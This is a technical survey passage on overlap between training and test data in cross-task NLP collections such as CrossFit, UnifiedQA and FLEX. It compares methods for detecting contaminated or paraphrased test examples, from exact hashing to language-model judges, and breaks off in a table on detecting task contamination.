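The most obvious error in CrossFit's lists is in the held-out inference partition, where SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs with inference labels, appears in both the training list and the test list. This is probably more than a misprint, because Ye and colleagues describe the training side as 57 classification tasks other than inference, and their list has 57 entries only if SICK is included.

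This partition has an average relative gain (ARG) of 16.94 per cent with multi-task training, over eight test tasks. If SICK's own gain was *g* per cent, the average over the other seven is:

(8 × 16.94 − *g*) / 7

Ye and colleagues chart the gains for individual tasks without printing the numbers, so any precise value for *g* here is hypothetical. The other seven tasks gained 13.65 per cent on average if SICK gained 40 per cent, and 19.36 per cent if it gained nothing. Their average would fall below 10 per cent only if SICK gained more than about 65 per cent. So the mistake probably doesn't overturn the finding that upstream training helps with inference, but it could easily change the size of the gain by several percentage points.

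Leaving SICK out of the average corrects only part of the problem. The partition is supposed to test inference without any inference training, but training on SICK may also have helped the model with the other seven tasks. SICK has three classes, so the five draws could supply up to 480 labelled examples. The only full correction is to remove SICK from the training list and retrain the model.

WNLI is a smaller problem in the same partition. It uses Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles, and the training list includes SuperGLUE's version of them. The two datasets may split the schemas differently, so some of WNLI's test sentences could be in the SuperGLUE version's training set.

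Probably no one has corrected the lists since. The April 2022 notice in CrossFit's repository is about data formatting and doesn't mention the partitions. As of August 2024, the repository was last updated on 28 April 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Anyone who uses CrossFit should therefore compare the lists, which takes one line of code, before training.

### Smaller problems in the other partitions

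Overlap also complicates Ye and colleagues' finding that classification and non-classification training help about equally with classification tasks, because the two kinds of training overlap differently with the tests. In the classification partition, models train on four ETHOS tasks and are tested on two others. In the non-classification partition, they train on no ETHOS tasks, but they train on predicting Yelp star ratings, which counts as regression, and are tested on whether Yelp reviews are positive or negative. A model that can predict the number of stars can nearly always tell whether a review is positive. So part of the benefit of non-classification training may come from a task that is nearly the same as sentiment classification.

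In the held-out reading comprehension partition, two of the nine test tasks, SQuAD and HotpotQA, also appear in training, but without their passages. If the partition keeps the datasets' original training and test splits, the test questions are new, but the model has already trained on the same style of question and answer. This partition has the highest ARG of the four that hold out a task type, at 32.81 per cent. The overlap may contribute to that, but reading comprehension might also be easier to improve.

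The held-out multiple-choice partition shares no references, but its training tasks, which are meant to exclude multiple choice, include MultiRC. Ye and colleagues label MultiRC as multiple choice in their table of tasks. An audit should therefore compare category labels as well as sources.

### UnifiedQA's twelve unseen datasets

Khashabi and colleagues compared the first version of UnifiedQA with four models that each trained on only one question format, using the twelve datasets they counted as unseen. Five of the twelve test sets are altered versions of other datasets:

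| Test set | Altered version of | UnifiedQA | Best single-format model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | – | 58.9 | 58.7 (extractive) |
| Quoref | – | 63.5 | 68.2 (abstractive) |
| Quoref-CS | Quoref | 55.3 | 58.0 (multiple-choice) |
| ROPES | – | 67.0 | 61.0 (multiple-choice) |
| ROPES-CS | ROPES | 45.5 | 44.4 (multiple-choice) |
| DROP | – | 32.5 | 30.7 (abstractive) |
| DROP-CS | DROP | 40.1 | 37.2 (multiple-choice) |
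| QASC | – | 68.5 | 67.9 (multiple-choice) |
| CommonsenseQA | – | 76.2 | 75.9 (multiple-choice) |
| NP-BoolQ | BoolQ | 81.3 | 79.1 (yes/no) |
| BoolQ-CS | BoolQ | 80.4 | 78.6 (yes/no) |
| MultiRC | – | 59.9 | 91.7 (yes/no) |

The altered versions of Quoref, ROPES and DROP don't overlap with the training data, because their originals are also test sets. But with them included, the twelve scores come from only eight separate sources. The two altered versions of BoolQ do overlap with the training data, which included BoolQ itself.

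An average without those two looks much less impressive:

| Test sets in the average | UnifiedQA | Abstractive model | Multiple-choice model | Lead over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 60.8 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 15.0 |
| Ten, without the BoolQ versions | 56.7 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 6.8 |
| Nine, without any yes/no datasets | 56.4 | 50.5 | 54.4 | 2.0 |

The abstractive and multiple-choice models are the best single-format models on average, which is why the table leaves out the other two.

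UnifiedQA's average falls because the two removed tests have its highest scores, and removing a model's best results always lowers its average, whether or not they involve overlap. The fall therefore doesn't show that overlap inflated UnifiedQA's average by four points or its lead by eight. Measuring inflation would require comparing scores on the same questions from models trained with and without the related BoolQ examples, while keeping some other yes/no training in both.

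The lead shrinks mainly because of the answer format. The abstractive and multiple-choice models never trained on yes/no questions, so they did badly on all three yes/no tests. MultiRC has no known link to BoolQ, but the multiple-choice model still scored only 9.7 on it, while UnifiedQA scored 59.9. Removing MultiRC as well cuts the lead from 6.8 points to 2.0.

A better comparison matches each test set with the model trained on its format, such as the extractive model for NewsQA. UnifiedQA's average is then 1.6 points higher over all twelve test sets and 1.5 points higher without the two BoolQ versions, so the overlap makes almost no difference in this comparison.

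The average over all twelve test sets includes two that closely resemble training data. Removing those two leaves ten test sets that aren't altered versions of anything in training, which is what most readers would expect "unseen" to mean. UnifiedQA's results still support the claim about unseen datasets after the removal, but with a lower average.

### Film reviews in FLEX

FLEX's training dataset SST-2 and its test dataset MR, which CrossFit calls Rotten Tomatoes, draw on the same film-review sentences. SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which uses MR's sentences with new sentiment labels.

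The original split does not prevent overlap here, because FLEX draws its test examples from all 10,662 sentences in MR. The version of the treebank with only positive and negative labels has 6,920 training sentences, about 65 per cent as many. The true overlap will differ somewhat, since the treebank divides some of the reviews into several sentences. The model also probably trained on only part of this material, because it processed 120,000 examples from eleven datasets, and GLUE's version of SST-2 adds many short phrases taken from the same sentences.

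CR, a dataset of customer reviews of products, provides a useful comparison. It's also a sentiment test with two classes, but it has no known link to SST-2. Bragg and colleagues measured the effect of upstream training on both, using FLEX's own episodes and the test data from LM-BFF, an earlier few-shot method:

| Test | Dataset | Without upstream training | With upstream training | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
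|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-BFF data, zero-shot | MR | 74.8 | 90.5 | 15.7 | 62% |
| LM-BFF data, zero-shot | CR | 78.8 | 92.1 | 13.3 | 63% |
| FLEX, zero-shot | MR | 77.1 | 90.8 | 13.7 | 60% |
| FLEX, zero-shot | CR | 85.4 | 93.7 | 8.3 | 57% |
| FLEX, few-shot | MR | 78.6 | 89.4 | 10.8 | 50% |
| FLEX, few-shot | CR | 90.1 | 93.2 | 3.1 | 31% |

On the LM-BFF data, MR gained 15.7 points and CR gained 13.3. If CR's gain shows the effect of sentiment training without shared sentences, most of MR's gain can be explained without overlap. MR also started from a lower score and had more room to improve. On both sets of test data, the zero-shot gains for MR and CR are almost equal as a share of the original errors.

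The few-shot results are less reassuring, since upstream training removed half of the errors on MR but less than a third on CR. Shared sentences could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the model already scored 90.1 on CR after a few examples, and its remaining errors may have been the hardest ones.

CR is an imperfect control. SST-2 and MR share the vocabulary of film criticism, so MR could benefit more than CR even if SST-2 and MR had no sentences in common. But FLEX's training data also includes Amazon product reviews, labelled by type of product, which may have helped with CR. Scoring the MR sentences that are in SST-2's training set separately from the rest would test the effect of the shared sentences more directly.

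Zero-shot scores on FLEX's two inference tests, SNLI and SciTail, rose by 30.7 and 26.2 points, so its evidence for large gains in domain transfer doesn't depend on MR.

### Overlap between task types

Tracing sources is harder when a language model has written the training tasks. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) created MUFFIN, a set of 68,014 training examples, by collecting many different instructions for each of 1,463 texts. ChatGPT wrote most of the instructions. The rest, along with 953 of the texts, came from the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. An auditor can trace the texts to a source, but not the instructions ChatGPT wrote. If one of those instructions describes the same task as a test set, the match could be a coincidence, or ChatGPT could have been trained on something similar.

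Lou and colleagues compared the instructions in the training sets with those in their four test benchmarks. They drew 200 instructions from each benchmark and used a small language model to convert these and the training instructions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then calculated the average similarity between each training set and each benchmark. They also asked ChatGPT to estimate how far the tasks overlapped.

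MUFFIN had relatively low similarity to all four benchmarks, so a generally closer match to the tests is unlikely to explain why it scored better than other machine-written training sets on three of them. The training sets most similar to Super-NaturalInstructions' test tasks were its own training tasks and two machine-written sets, Dynosaur and Unnatural Instructions. All three pair one instruction with many inputs, as the test tasks do, so the similarity measure may partly reflect the style of the instructions.

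An average also barely changes when there are only a few close matches. Suppose a training set has 1,000 instructions, and a test instruction has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Replacing one training instruction with an exact copy of the test instruction raises the average only from 0.1 to 0.1009, even though the model has now trained on the test task. Reporting the closest match for each test instruction, and reading the highest-scoring pairs, would be much more informative.

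Lou and colleagues handled known overlap more strictly. Some tasks in T0's test set are also in the training data of Super-NaturalInstructions, which they used for comparison, so they kept only COPA and five inference tests: CB, RTE and the three rounds of ANLI. Flan-T5 was trained on a large instruction collection, so they also left out its scores on benchmarks it had trained on. Both decisions make the comparisons fairer, but the reduced test set covers fewer abilities than the original.

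Collections that combine images and text have the same problem. MultiInstruct draws its 53 training tasks and nine test tasks from just 21 datasets, which means many tasks share a source. *Towards Robust Instruction Tuning on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Han, Chen and Poria, 2024) uses MultiInstruct to test whether rewording the instructions in many ways improves training. For one model, InstructBLIP, it leaves out two of the nine test tasks, reading text in an image and dialogue about an image, because the model's earlier training overlapped with them in both task and data. It keeps both tasks for another model, OFA.

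This is reasonable because whether a task is unseen depends on the model as well as the collection, but it means that the two models' averages cover different tasks. After training on the smaller version of the original data, OFA averaged 39.05 over nine tasks and InstructBLIP averaged 35.07 over seven, a difference of 4.0 points. On the seven shared tasks, OFA averaged 40.98, and the difference was 5.9 points. The main result of Han and colleagues hardly changes, since rewording the instructions raised OFA's average by 3.4 points over nine tasks and 3.5 over seven.

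## Finding test examples that also appear in training data

Tracing sources shows which datasets could share examples, but an auditor has to compare the examples to find out whether they do. The datasets in most collections are public, so anyone can search the training and test examples for matches. Checking for overlap with a base model's pretraining data requires other methods if that data is secret.

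The simplest methods find only identical text, while the most powerful can recognise the same question in different words. For example, the test set of the trivia dataset TriviaQA contains "What is measured by a Hygrometer?", and its training set contains "what does a hygrometer measure?" The answer to both is humidity. A good method should flag this pair, but it should not flag the same test question paired with "Who invented the hygrometer?"

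### Exact matches

An exact-match search first normalises the text by removing unimportant differences such as capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. It then computes a hash for each example, a short code that is in practice the same only for identical text, and looks for hashes that appear in both the test and training data. This is fast even for very large datasets.

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), AI agents select training data and can check it for overlap with eight benchmarks. The check hashes each question together with its answer, so it can miss a copied question if the answer is worded differently. It also returns "CLEAN" for a benchmark whenever the exact match rate is below 5 per cent and the near match rate is below 10 per cent, so a training set that passes can still contain test questions.

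The two hygrometer questions still differ after normalisation, so an exact-match search misses them. Such a search can nevertheless catch serious mistakes, even in data that others have already checked. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with openly published data. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

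### Shared word sequences

Most developers search for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The usual procedure is:

1. Normalise the training and test texts.
2. List every run of *n* words in each test example.
3. Look up each run in an index of the training data.
4. Flag the test example if enough of its runs are there.

Auditors commonly set *n* between 8 and 13, although Spiesberger and colleagues found values from 10 to 20 in recent developers' reports. Rules also differ on how many runs must match. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a single shared run of 13 words as overlap. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) instead uses strings of 50 characters and calculates the share of a test example's strings that appear in the training text:

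η = (number of strings found in the training text) / (number of strings in the example)

An example is "clean" if η is below 20 per cent, "dirty" if it is at least 80 per cent, and "suspicious" in between. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that overlap rates from different studies aren't directly comparable because of such differences.

A small *n* produces more false matches, but even long matches can be meaningless. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Two different questions about group theory have the same four options: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Counting the option letters, the questions share a run of 12 words.

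Several methods can reduce these errors. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of common 13-word runs, including lists of options like this one, that the search is meant to ignore. *IronLLM* (2026) uses runs of five words and gives rare ones more weight. *MixtureVitae* (2025) filters out exam instructions and other standard phrases, then ignores any run that also appears in the benchmark's own training set. This last step would be a mistake in an audit of a cross-task collection, because that training set may be part of the upstream data, and the search would then miss some of the overlap it was meant to find.

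Short questions cause the opposite problem. The hygrometer test question has only six words, so a search for runs of eight or more can't flag it, even if the training set contains an exact copy. *Hubble* (2025) describes a search that looks for the whole text if the text has up to 40 tokens, and for runs half its length if it has more. This would find an exact copy of the question, but not the reworded version, because the longest run the two share is "a hygrometer".

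For large collections of long texts, MinHash is a quick way to find candidates without comparing every pair. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its use for removing near-duplicate web pages, with runs of five tokens and 26 groups of 11 hash values per page. Two pages become a candidate pair if all 11 values match in at least one group. If their similarity is *s*, the probability of this is about:

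1 − (1 − *s*¹¹)²⁶

This gives 90 per cent for a similarity of 0.8 but only 9 per cent for 0.6, so MinHash is good at finding lightly edited copies but would miss most heavily reworded passages.

### Shared words in any order

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, use a method that can ignore word order. They remove common words such as "the", count the remaining words in each example, and treat the counts as a vector. The similarity of two examples with vectors **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them:

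(**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The similarity score between a test example and a training example is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Each test example gets the score of its closest training example, and the average of these scores measures the overlap between the two sets.

Without common words, the hygrometer questions become "measured hygrometer" and "hygrometer measure". They share one of two words, so their similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. "Who invented the hygrometer?" also scores 0.5, so no threshold can separate the duplicate from the unrelated question. Reducing words to their stems would solve this case, because "measured" and "measure" would count as the same word.

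Ignoring word order and common words can also hide a change of meaning. In SST-2, the film-review dataset, the training sentence "good movie." and the test sentence "it's still not a good movie." have a similarity of 100 per cent, but opposite labels.

Elangovan and colleagues also sorted the SST-2 test sentences by similarity to the training data. Across four groups of equal size, a fine-tuned model's accuracy showed no clear trend, at 92.8, 93.2, 94.1 and 92.9 per cent. When the sentences were divided into bands of unequal size, accuracy was 85.0 per cent in the least similar band and 96.8 per cent in the most similar, but the least similar band contained only 1.1 per cent of the test set.

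Elangovan and colleagues found better evidence in AIMed, a dataset about interactions between proteins. It has no official test set, so researchers divide it into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. They divided it once at random and once with all examples from the same document in the same part. Keeping documents together lowered the average similarity between test and training examples from 97.0 to 67.1 per cent, and the F1 score of a model called BioBERT from 77.9 to 64.4. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Two other models also lost at least 13 points. Both procedures test every example once, so a different choice of test examples can't explain the fall.

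### Comparing meaning

Sentence embeddings can match questions that have few words in common. Lou and colleagues used them to compare the meaning of instructions. To find overlap, an auditor computes an embedding for every example, finds the closest training example to each test example, and flags pairs whose similarity is above a threshold.

Choosing a similarity threshold that works for every subject is hard. Yang and colleagues found that abstract algebra questions in MMLU resemble each other more than sociology questions do. A threshold of 0.8 might work for algebra but would miss rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

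They therefore use embeddings only to find candidates, and have a language model make the decision:

1. For each test example, find the *k* training examples with the most similar embeddings.
2. Give each pair to a strong language model, such as GPT-4.
3. Ask whether the training example is a rephrased version of the test example, and record the pair if the answer is yes.

The first step leaves far fewer pairs to check. When Yang and colleagues compared MMLU's 14,042 questions with 184,000 training examples from FLAN, they set *k* to 1, so GPT-4 checked about 14,000 pairs instead of 2.6 billion.

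The methods would treat the test question about the hygrometer as follows:

| Method | "what does a hygrometer measure?" | "Who invented the hygrometer?" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Misses it | Correctly ignores it |
| Shared run of 8 to 13 words | Misses it | Correctly ignores it |
| Shared words in any order | Scores 0.5 | Scores 0.5 |
| Sentence embeddings | Very likely a high score | Probably lower, but possibly above the threshold |
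| Language model | Very likely flags it | Very likely rejects it |

### Rephrased test questions

To test the methods, Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase or translate benchmark questions. They then made sets of 200 pairs from three MMLU subjects, half of them a question with its rephrased version and half of them random pairs. The ranges below cover the F1 scores on the three subjects:

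| Method | Exact copies | Rephrased in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 words | 0.82–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.94–1.00 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embeddings, then a language model | 1.00 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The zeros for n-gram search, which looks for shared runs of words, exaggerate its weakness because Yang and colleagues' rephrasing procedure checks each new version with a detector such as n-gram search and rephrases again if it finds a match. The results show that paraphrases can evade the search, but not how often ordinary paraphrases do. The random pairs also make the test easier than a real audit, where many candidates are different questions on the same topic.

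Training on rephrased test questions raised Llama 2 13B's score on MMLU from 54.8 to 85.9 per cent, and on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.7 to 95.3 per cent. The MMLU versions had new wording for both the questions and the options. This was an extreme case, because the model trained on a rephrased version of the whole test set, and did so 16 times for MMLU.

Yang and colleagues also found paraphrases in existing datasets. The part of FLAN with written-out reasoning contains versions of 76 MMLU test questions, or 0.5 per cent of the test set. In one, a question about which meat is in a Reuben sandwich comes with a passage that gives the answer. In MATH, a dataset of competition problems, 79 of the 5,000 test problems have a rephrased version in the training set.

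### Repeated questions in three trivia datasets

People can recognise paraphrases too. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) studied TriviaQA and two datasets of search-engine questions, Natural Questions (from Google) and WebQuestions. The makers of all three had randomly split their questions into training, development and test sets, with no exact duplicates.

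Lewis and colleagues first searched for answer overlap. They normalised all the accepted answers and checked whether any accepted answer to a test question was also accepted for a training question.

For question overlap, they drew 1,000 questions from each test set and took these steps:

1. List the training questions that share an accepted answer with the test question, or have one that contains or is part of one of its answers.
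2. If there are more than 50, keep the 50 that share the most words with the test question.
3. If there are none, count the test question as new.
4. Otherwise, have an expert look for a paraphrase with the same answer.

Three experts shared the work. Two of them judged the same sample of 100 questions and agreed on 93 per cent of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, which corrects for chance agreement).

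| Dataset | Test answers also in training | Test questions with a paraphrase in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% |

An exact-match search would have found none of these repeated questions. Most were easy for people to spot, since 81 of the 100 pairs that Lewis and colleagues examined more closely differed by only one or two words. TriviaQA's higher rate of answer overlap may be partly due to its longer lists of accepted answers, which average 13.7 answers per question, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions.

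Lewis and colleagues then compared seven models on three groups of questions: those with a paraphrase in training, those with only the answer in training, and those with neither. RAG, DPR and FiD look up Wikipedia passages before they answer, while T5-11B and BART answer from memory. The last two models simply copy the answer to the most similar training question, using either embeddings or shared words to find it. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

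| Model | Natural Questions, all | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither | TriviaQA, repeated question / neither | WebQuestions, repeated question / neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 82.7 / 29.2 | 81.0 / 21.1 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 | 80.4 / 31.6 | 74.1 / 22.2 |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 87.5 / 42.8 | – |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | – | 82.1 / 22.0 |
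| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 67.3 / 0.8 | 71.5 / 1.6 |
| Copying, embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 78.8 / 0.0 |
| Copying, shared words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 68.8 / 0.0 | 63.9 / 0.0 |

On Natural Questions, BART scored about the same as the model that copies answers using embeddings. About 86 per cent of BART's correct answers were to questions repeated from the training data, compared with about 46 per cent of FiD's. This difference is not visible in the overall scores. Of the seven models, T5-11B ranked first on repeated questions but fourth on those where neither the question nor the answer was repeated.

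The questions in the two groups also differ in difficulty, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure how much overlap inflated the results. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to recur in the training data and may also be easier to guess. T5-11B was also trained on the development questions, which Lewis and colleagues hadn't checked for overlap, so some test questions classed as new may have overlapped with its training data.

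### Nearest neighbours and how a dataset was made

Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from real searches, where many people ask the same thing. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether overlap depends on how a dataset's makers collected it. They sorted collection methods into four kinds, from the least to the most natural:

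- **Synthetic:** the text comes from templates or from crowdworkers following very strict rules.
- **Crowdsourced:** crowdworkers write the text and supply the labels.
- **Artificial labels:** the text comes from real use, but crowdworkers label it.
- **User-generated:** both the text and the labels come from real use.

They studied eleven datasets: WinoGrande, CSQA 2.0, ANLI, MNLI, SQuAD 2.0, MRPC, Natural Questions, TweetEval, SST-2, AG News and IMDb. For eight classification datasets, they used embeddings to find the closest training example to each evaluation example, then copied its label. They also split the evaluation examples by whether this label was correct, and tested a fine-tuned model called RoBERTa-large on each part. The table runs roughly from the least to the most natural dataset, with all figures in per cent:

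| Dataset | Random label correct | Copied label correct | Model accuracy where the copied label is right | Model accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 49.6 | 51.8 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| ANLI | 33.9 | 35.3 | 62.6 | 54.5 |
| MNLI | 33.2 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 88.4 |
| MRPC | 56.5 | 62.7 | 91.6 | 83.8 |
| TweetEval | 45.5 | 81.1 | 97.1 | 83.2 |
| SST-2 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 98.7 | 88.6 |
| AG News | 25.7 | 89.8 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
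| IMDb | 50.2 | 72.8 | 96.9 | 90.2 |

Copying labels hardly helps on WinoGrande or ANLI, whose creators controlled the content or set out to fool existing models. It works much better on tweets, reviews and news articles. As Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge, the more natural datasets are also easier, so the collection method may not explain the difference. A correctly copied label also doesn't imply a duplicate, since two different articles about a football match will both have the label "sports".

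They also measured overlap without labels, by averaging each evaluation example's similarity to its five closest training examples. The dataset averages ranged from 0.52 for CSQA 2.0, a set of crowdsourced yes/no questions, to 0.75 for AG News. The pattern was less regular here, with TweetEval at 0.56 and ANLI at 0.66. Using only 1,000 training examples reduced MNLI's average from 0.62 to 0.38, so a larger training set can appear to have more overlap just because it offers more chances for a close match.

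Splitting test examples by whether the copied label is correct helps find difficult ones, but some of these are difficult because their labels are bad. Kambhatla and colleagues inspected 100 cases in which copying failed, and in most of them one of the two examples had an ambiguous or wrong label.

In a cross-task collection, copying labels works only if the training and test tasks have the same labels, as in most of FLEX's domain transfer. An auditor can still use the similarity scores for other pairs of tasks.

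### Which parts to compare

A converted example may contain an instruction, a question, answer options and a passage. It's best to compare these parts separately, because unrelated examples can look alike if they share an instruction, and two copies of a question can look different if only one comes with a long passage.

The best part of a test example to search for in training data depends on the task. *Infini-gram mini* uses the question for ordinary question answering and the passage for reading comprehension, because answers are often too short to identify an example. The overlapping answers found by Lewis and colleagues include "8", "2011" and "India", which could belong to thousands of different questions. Matching answers is still a good way to find candidates for closer inspection, which is how Lewis and colleagues used it.

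To confirm example overlap, an auditor should check both the question and the answer. *IronLLM* counts a training example as overlapping only if it matches the benchmark question in both meaning and what it tests. *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions* (Hartill, 2024) similarly uses both input and output to search UnifiedQA's training mixture. A shared passage with a different question is source overlap and should be counted separately.

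Whether a similar training example counts as contamination can depend on the purpose of the test. One GSM-8K test problem asks about the ages of Emil's father and brother, and a training problem has the same structure with different names and numbers. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is contamination. It probably isn't if the test is meant to measure how well a model solves a familiar type of problem, but it does weaken a claim that the model can work out new ones.

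### Setting thresholds by inspection

An auditor can choose a threshold by sampling pairs from several ranges of similarity, judging them by hand and calculating the share of real duplicates in each range. Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar method on the programming benchmarks MBPP and CodeForces, but had a language model judge the pairs. Fewer than 1 per cent of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60 to 85 per cent above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore flag some pairs that are not duplicates and miss many that are. These figures apply to one embedding model and two programming benchmarks, so a builder would have to repeat the process for other data.

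The language model used as a judge also needs checking, and Spiesberger and colleagues did this with 190 pairs labelled by hand. Their judge flagged at least 96 per cent of the pairs with the same task and wrongly flagged at most 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates. But it missed 30.4 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 per cent of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem was more general than the test problem, so that solving the first would also solve the second.

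If duplicates are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly unrelated pairs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate pairs are duplicates, and the judge flags 96 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 96 duplicates and 495 unrelated pairs, so only about one in six flagged pairs will be duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model check the flagged pairs again.

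### Recent comparisons

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested standard detection methods on the duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's training data. The best single method, OpenAI's search for shared strings of 50 characters, found 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3 per cent of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together found 10.9 and 0.6 per cent, respectively.

These rates are low partly because the definition of duplicates is broad. In 63 per cent of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems have different descriptions but the same algorithm, and a text search isn't designed to find those. However, about 176 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs are nearly word-for-word copies, and the best method found only 75 pairs of any kind, so it missed at least 101 of the near-copies.

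In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) used a narrower definition and found a much smaller gap. Their software searches for runs of ten tokens but allows similar words, insertions and deletions. They checked 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks against 1.4 trillion tokens of web text. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and the more flexible search added 36. They reviewed those 36 by hand and confirmed 29, of which 18 had small changes in wording and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. The search compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" and would miss most thorough paraphrases.

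The best way so far to find a test question that has been completely reworded in the training data is to search for candidates and have a language model judge them. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that a web search with a language model as judge was significantly more accurate than looking up exact questions in an index of training text. Checking more candidates also finds more duplicates. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, 28.4 per cent of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9 per cent had one among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset. Yang and colleagues' setting of one candidate per question would miss many of these duplicates.

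Using a large model to judge 100 candidates for every test question takes a lot of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues trained smaller models on the large model's judgements. The better one found 89 per cent of the MBPP duplicates in a separate set of pairs, and 98 per cent of its flags were correct. Those figures probably measure agreement with the large model rather than with people, so an auditor would still need to check a sample by hand. Cross-task collections, especially those with few-shot training sets, are tiny compared with web-scale training data, so their builders can often use the large model and read every pair it flags.

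## Checking what the base model had already seen

A search for matching examples covers the data a developer adds during upstream training. By then, the base model has usually been trained on a very large amount of text, and sometimes on labelled datasets. If that earlier data included a held-out task, the task isn't new to the model, even if the partition has no mistakes.

### T5 and its labelled tasks

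Raffel and colleagues trained the original public T5 checkpoints on web text mixed with labelled tasks, including SQuAD, translation, news summarisation and most of the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. For CrossFit, Ye and colleagues used T5-v1.1, which had not been trained on these labelled tasks, only on C4, T5's collection of web text.

CrossFit uses BART-Base for most of its results and T5-v1.1 only to check whether upstream training helps other models too. That check uses the held-out paraphrase partition, where two of the four test tasks, MRPC and QQP, come from GLUE. The original T5 had already been trained on both, so its results couldn't have shown how well a model learns them as new tasks.

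FLEX has a related problem. Bragg and colleagues built their few-shot model on UnifiedQA, which started from an original T5 checkpoint. They state in a footnote that FLEX contains no labelled dataset that UnifiedQA or T5 had already been trained on. Their dataset list contradicts this, because FLEX uses six GLUE tasks for upstream training (MNLI, MRPC, QNLI, QQP, RTE and SST-2) and two more for validation (CoLA and WNLI). T5 had been trained on all of these except WNLI.

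The footnote is correct if it refers only to FLEX's twelve test datasets. Bragg and colleagues deliberately excluded GLUE tasks from the test datasets, and none of the twelve was among the datasets T5 had trained on. But T5 had trained on SST-2, which shares many film-review sentences with MR, one of the twelve. So even the MR score "without upstream training" probably comes from a model that had trained on labelled versions of some test sentences.

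T5's earlier training also affected the choice of final model, which was the version with the best validation score. For task transfer, the validation dataset was CoLA. T5 had already trained on CoLA, so a good score on it was weak evidence that the model could learn an unfamiliar type of task.

Earlier training on a task doesn't guarantee a high score, however. T5 had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled inference examples from MNLI. Yet on the LM-BFF version of SNLI, which has the same three labels, the UnifiedQA-based model scored only 54.4 per cent with no examples and no upstream training. LM-BFF, which starts from a model trained on unlabelled text, scored 49.5. After FLEX's upstream training, which presents MNLI in the same question format as the test, the UnifiedQA-based model's score rose to 83.8. The model may have lost much of what T5 learned about inference, or been unable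 to use it in a new format.

### Four ways to look for task contamination

T5's labelled training tasks are public, but outsiders often don't know what larger models have trained on. Li and Flanigan (2024) tried four ways of finding this out in *Task Contamination*. They distinguish test data contamination, where a model has trained on the test examples and their labels, from task contamination, where it has trained on any labelled examples of the task. With task contamination, the test examples may still be new to the model, but the evaluation is no longer few-shot or zero-shot.

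The study covered twelve models. Five were from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, from the original davinci of 2020 to the GPT-3.5-turbo of March 2023. The other seven had downloadable weights: Fairseq MoE, GPT-J, OPT, BLOOM, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. The tests used 16 classification datasets and Spider, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. CrossFit includes Spider and all nine of these classification datasets that were released before 2021, so the results are directly relevant to collections of this kind.

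| Method | What counts as evidence | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the training data | Labelled examples of the task | That the data is clean, since examples in an unexpected format are easy to miss |
| Extracting examples | The model writes examples of the task on request | Whether the model remembers them or makes them up |
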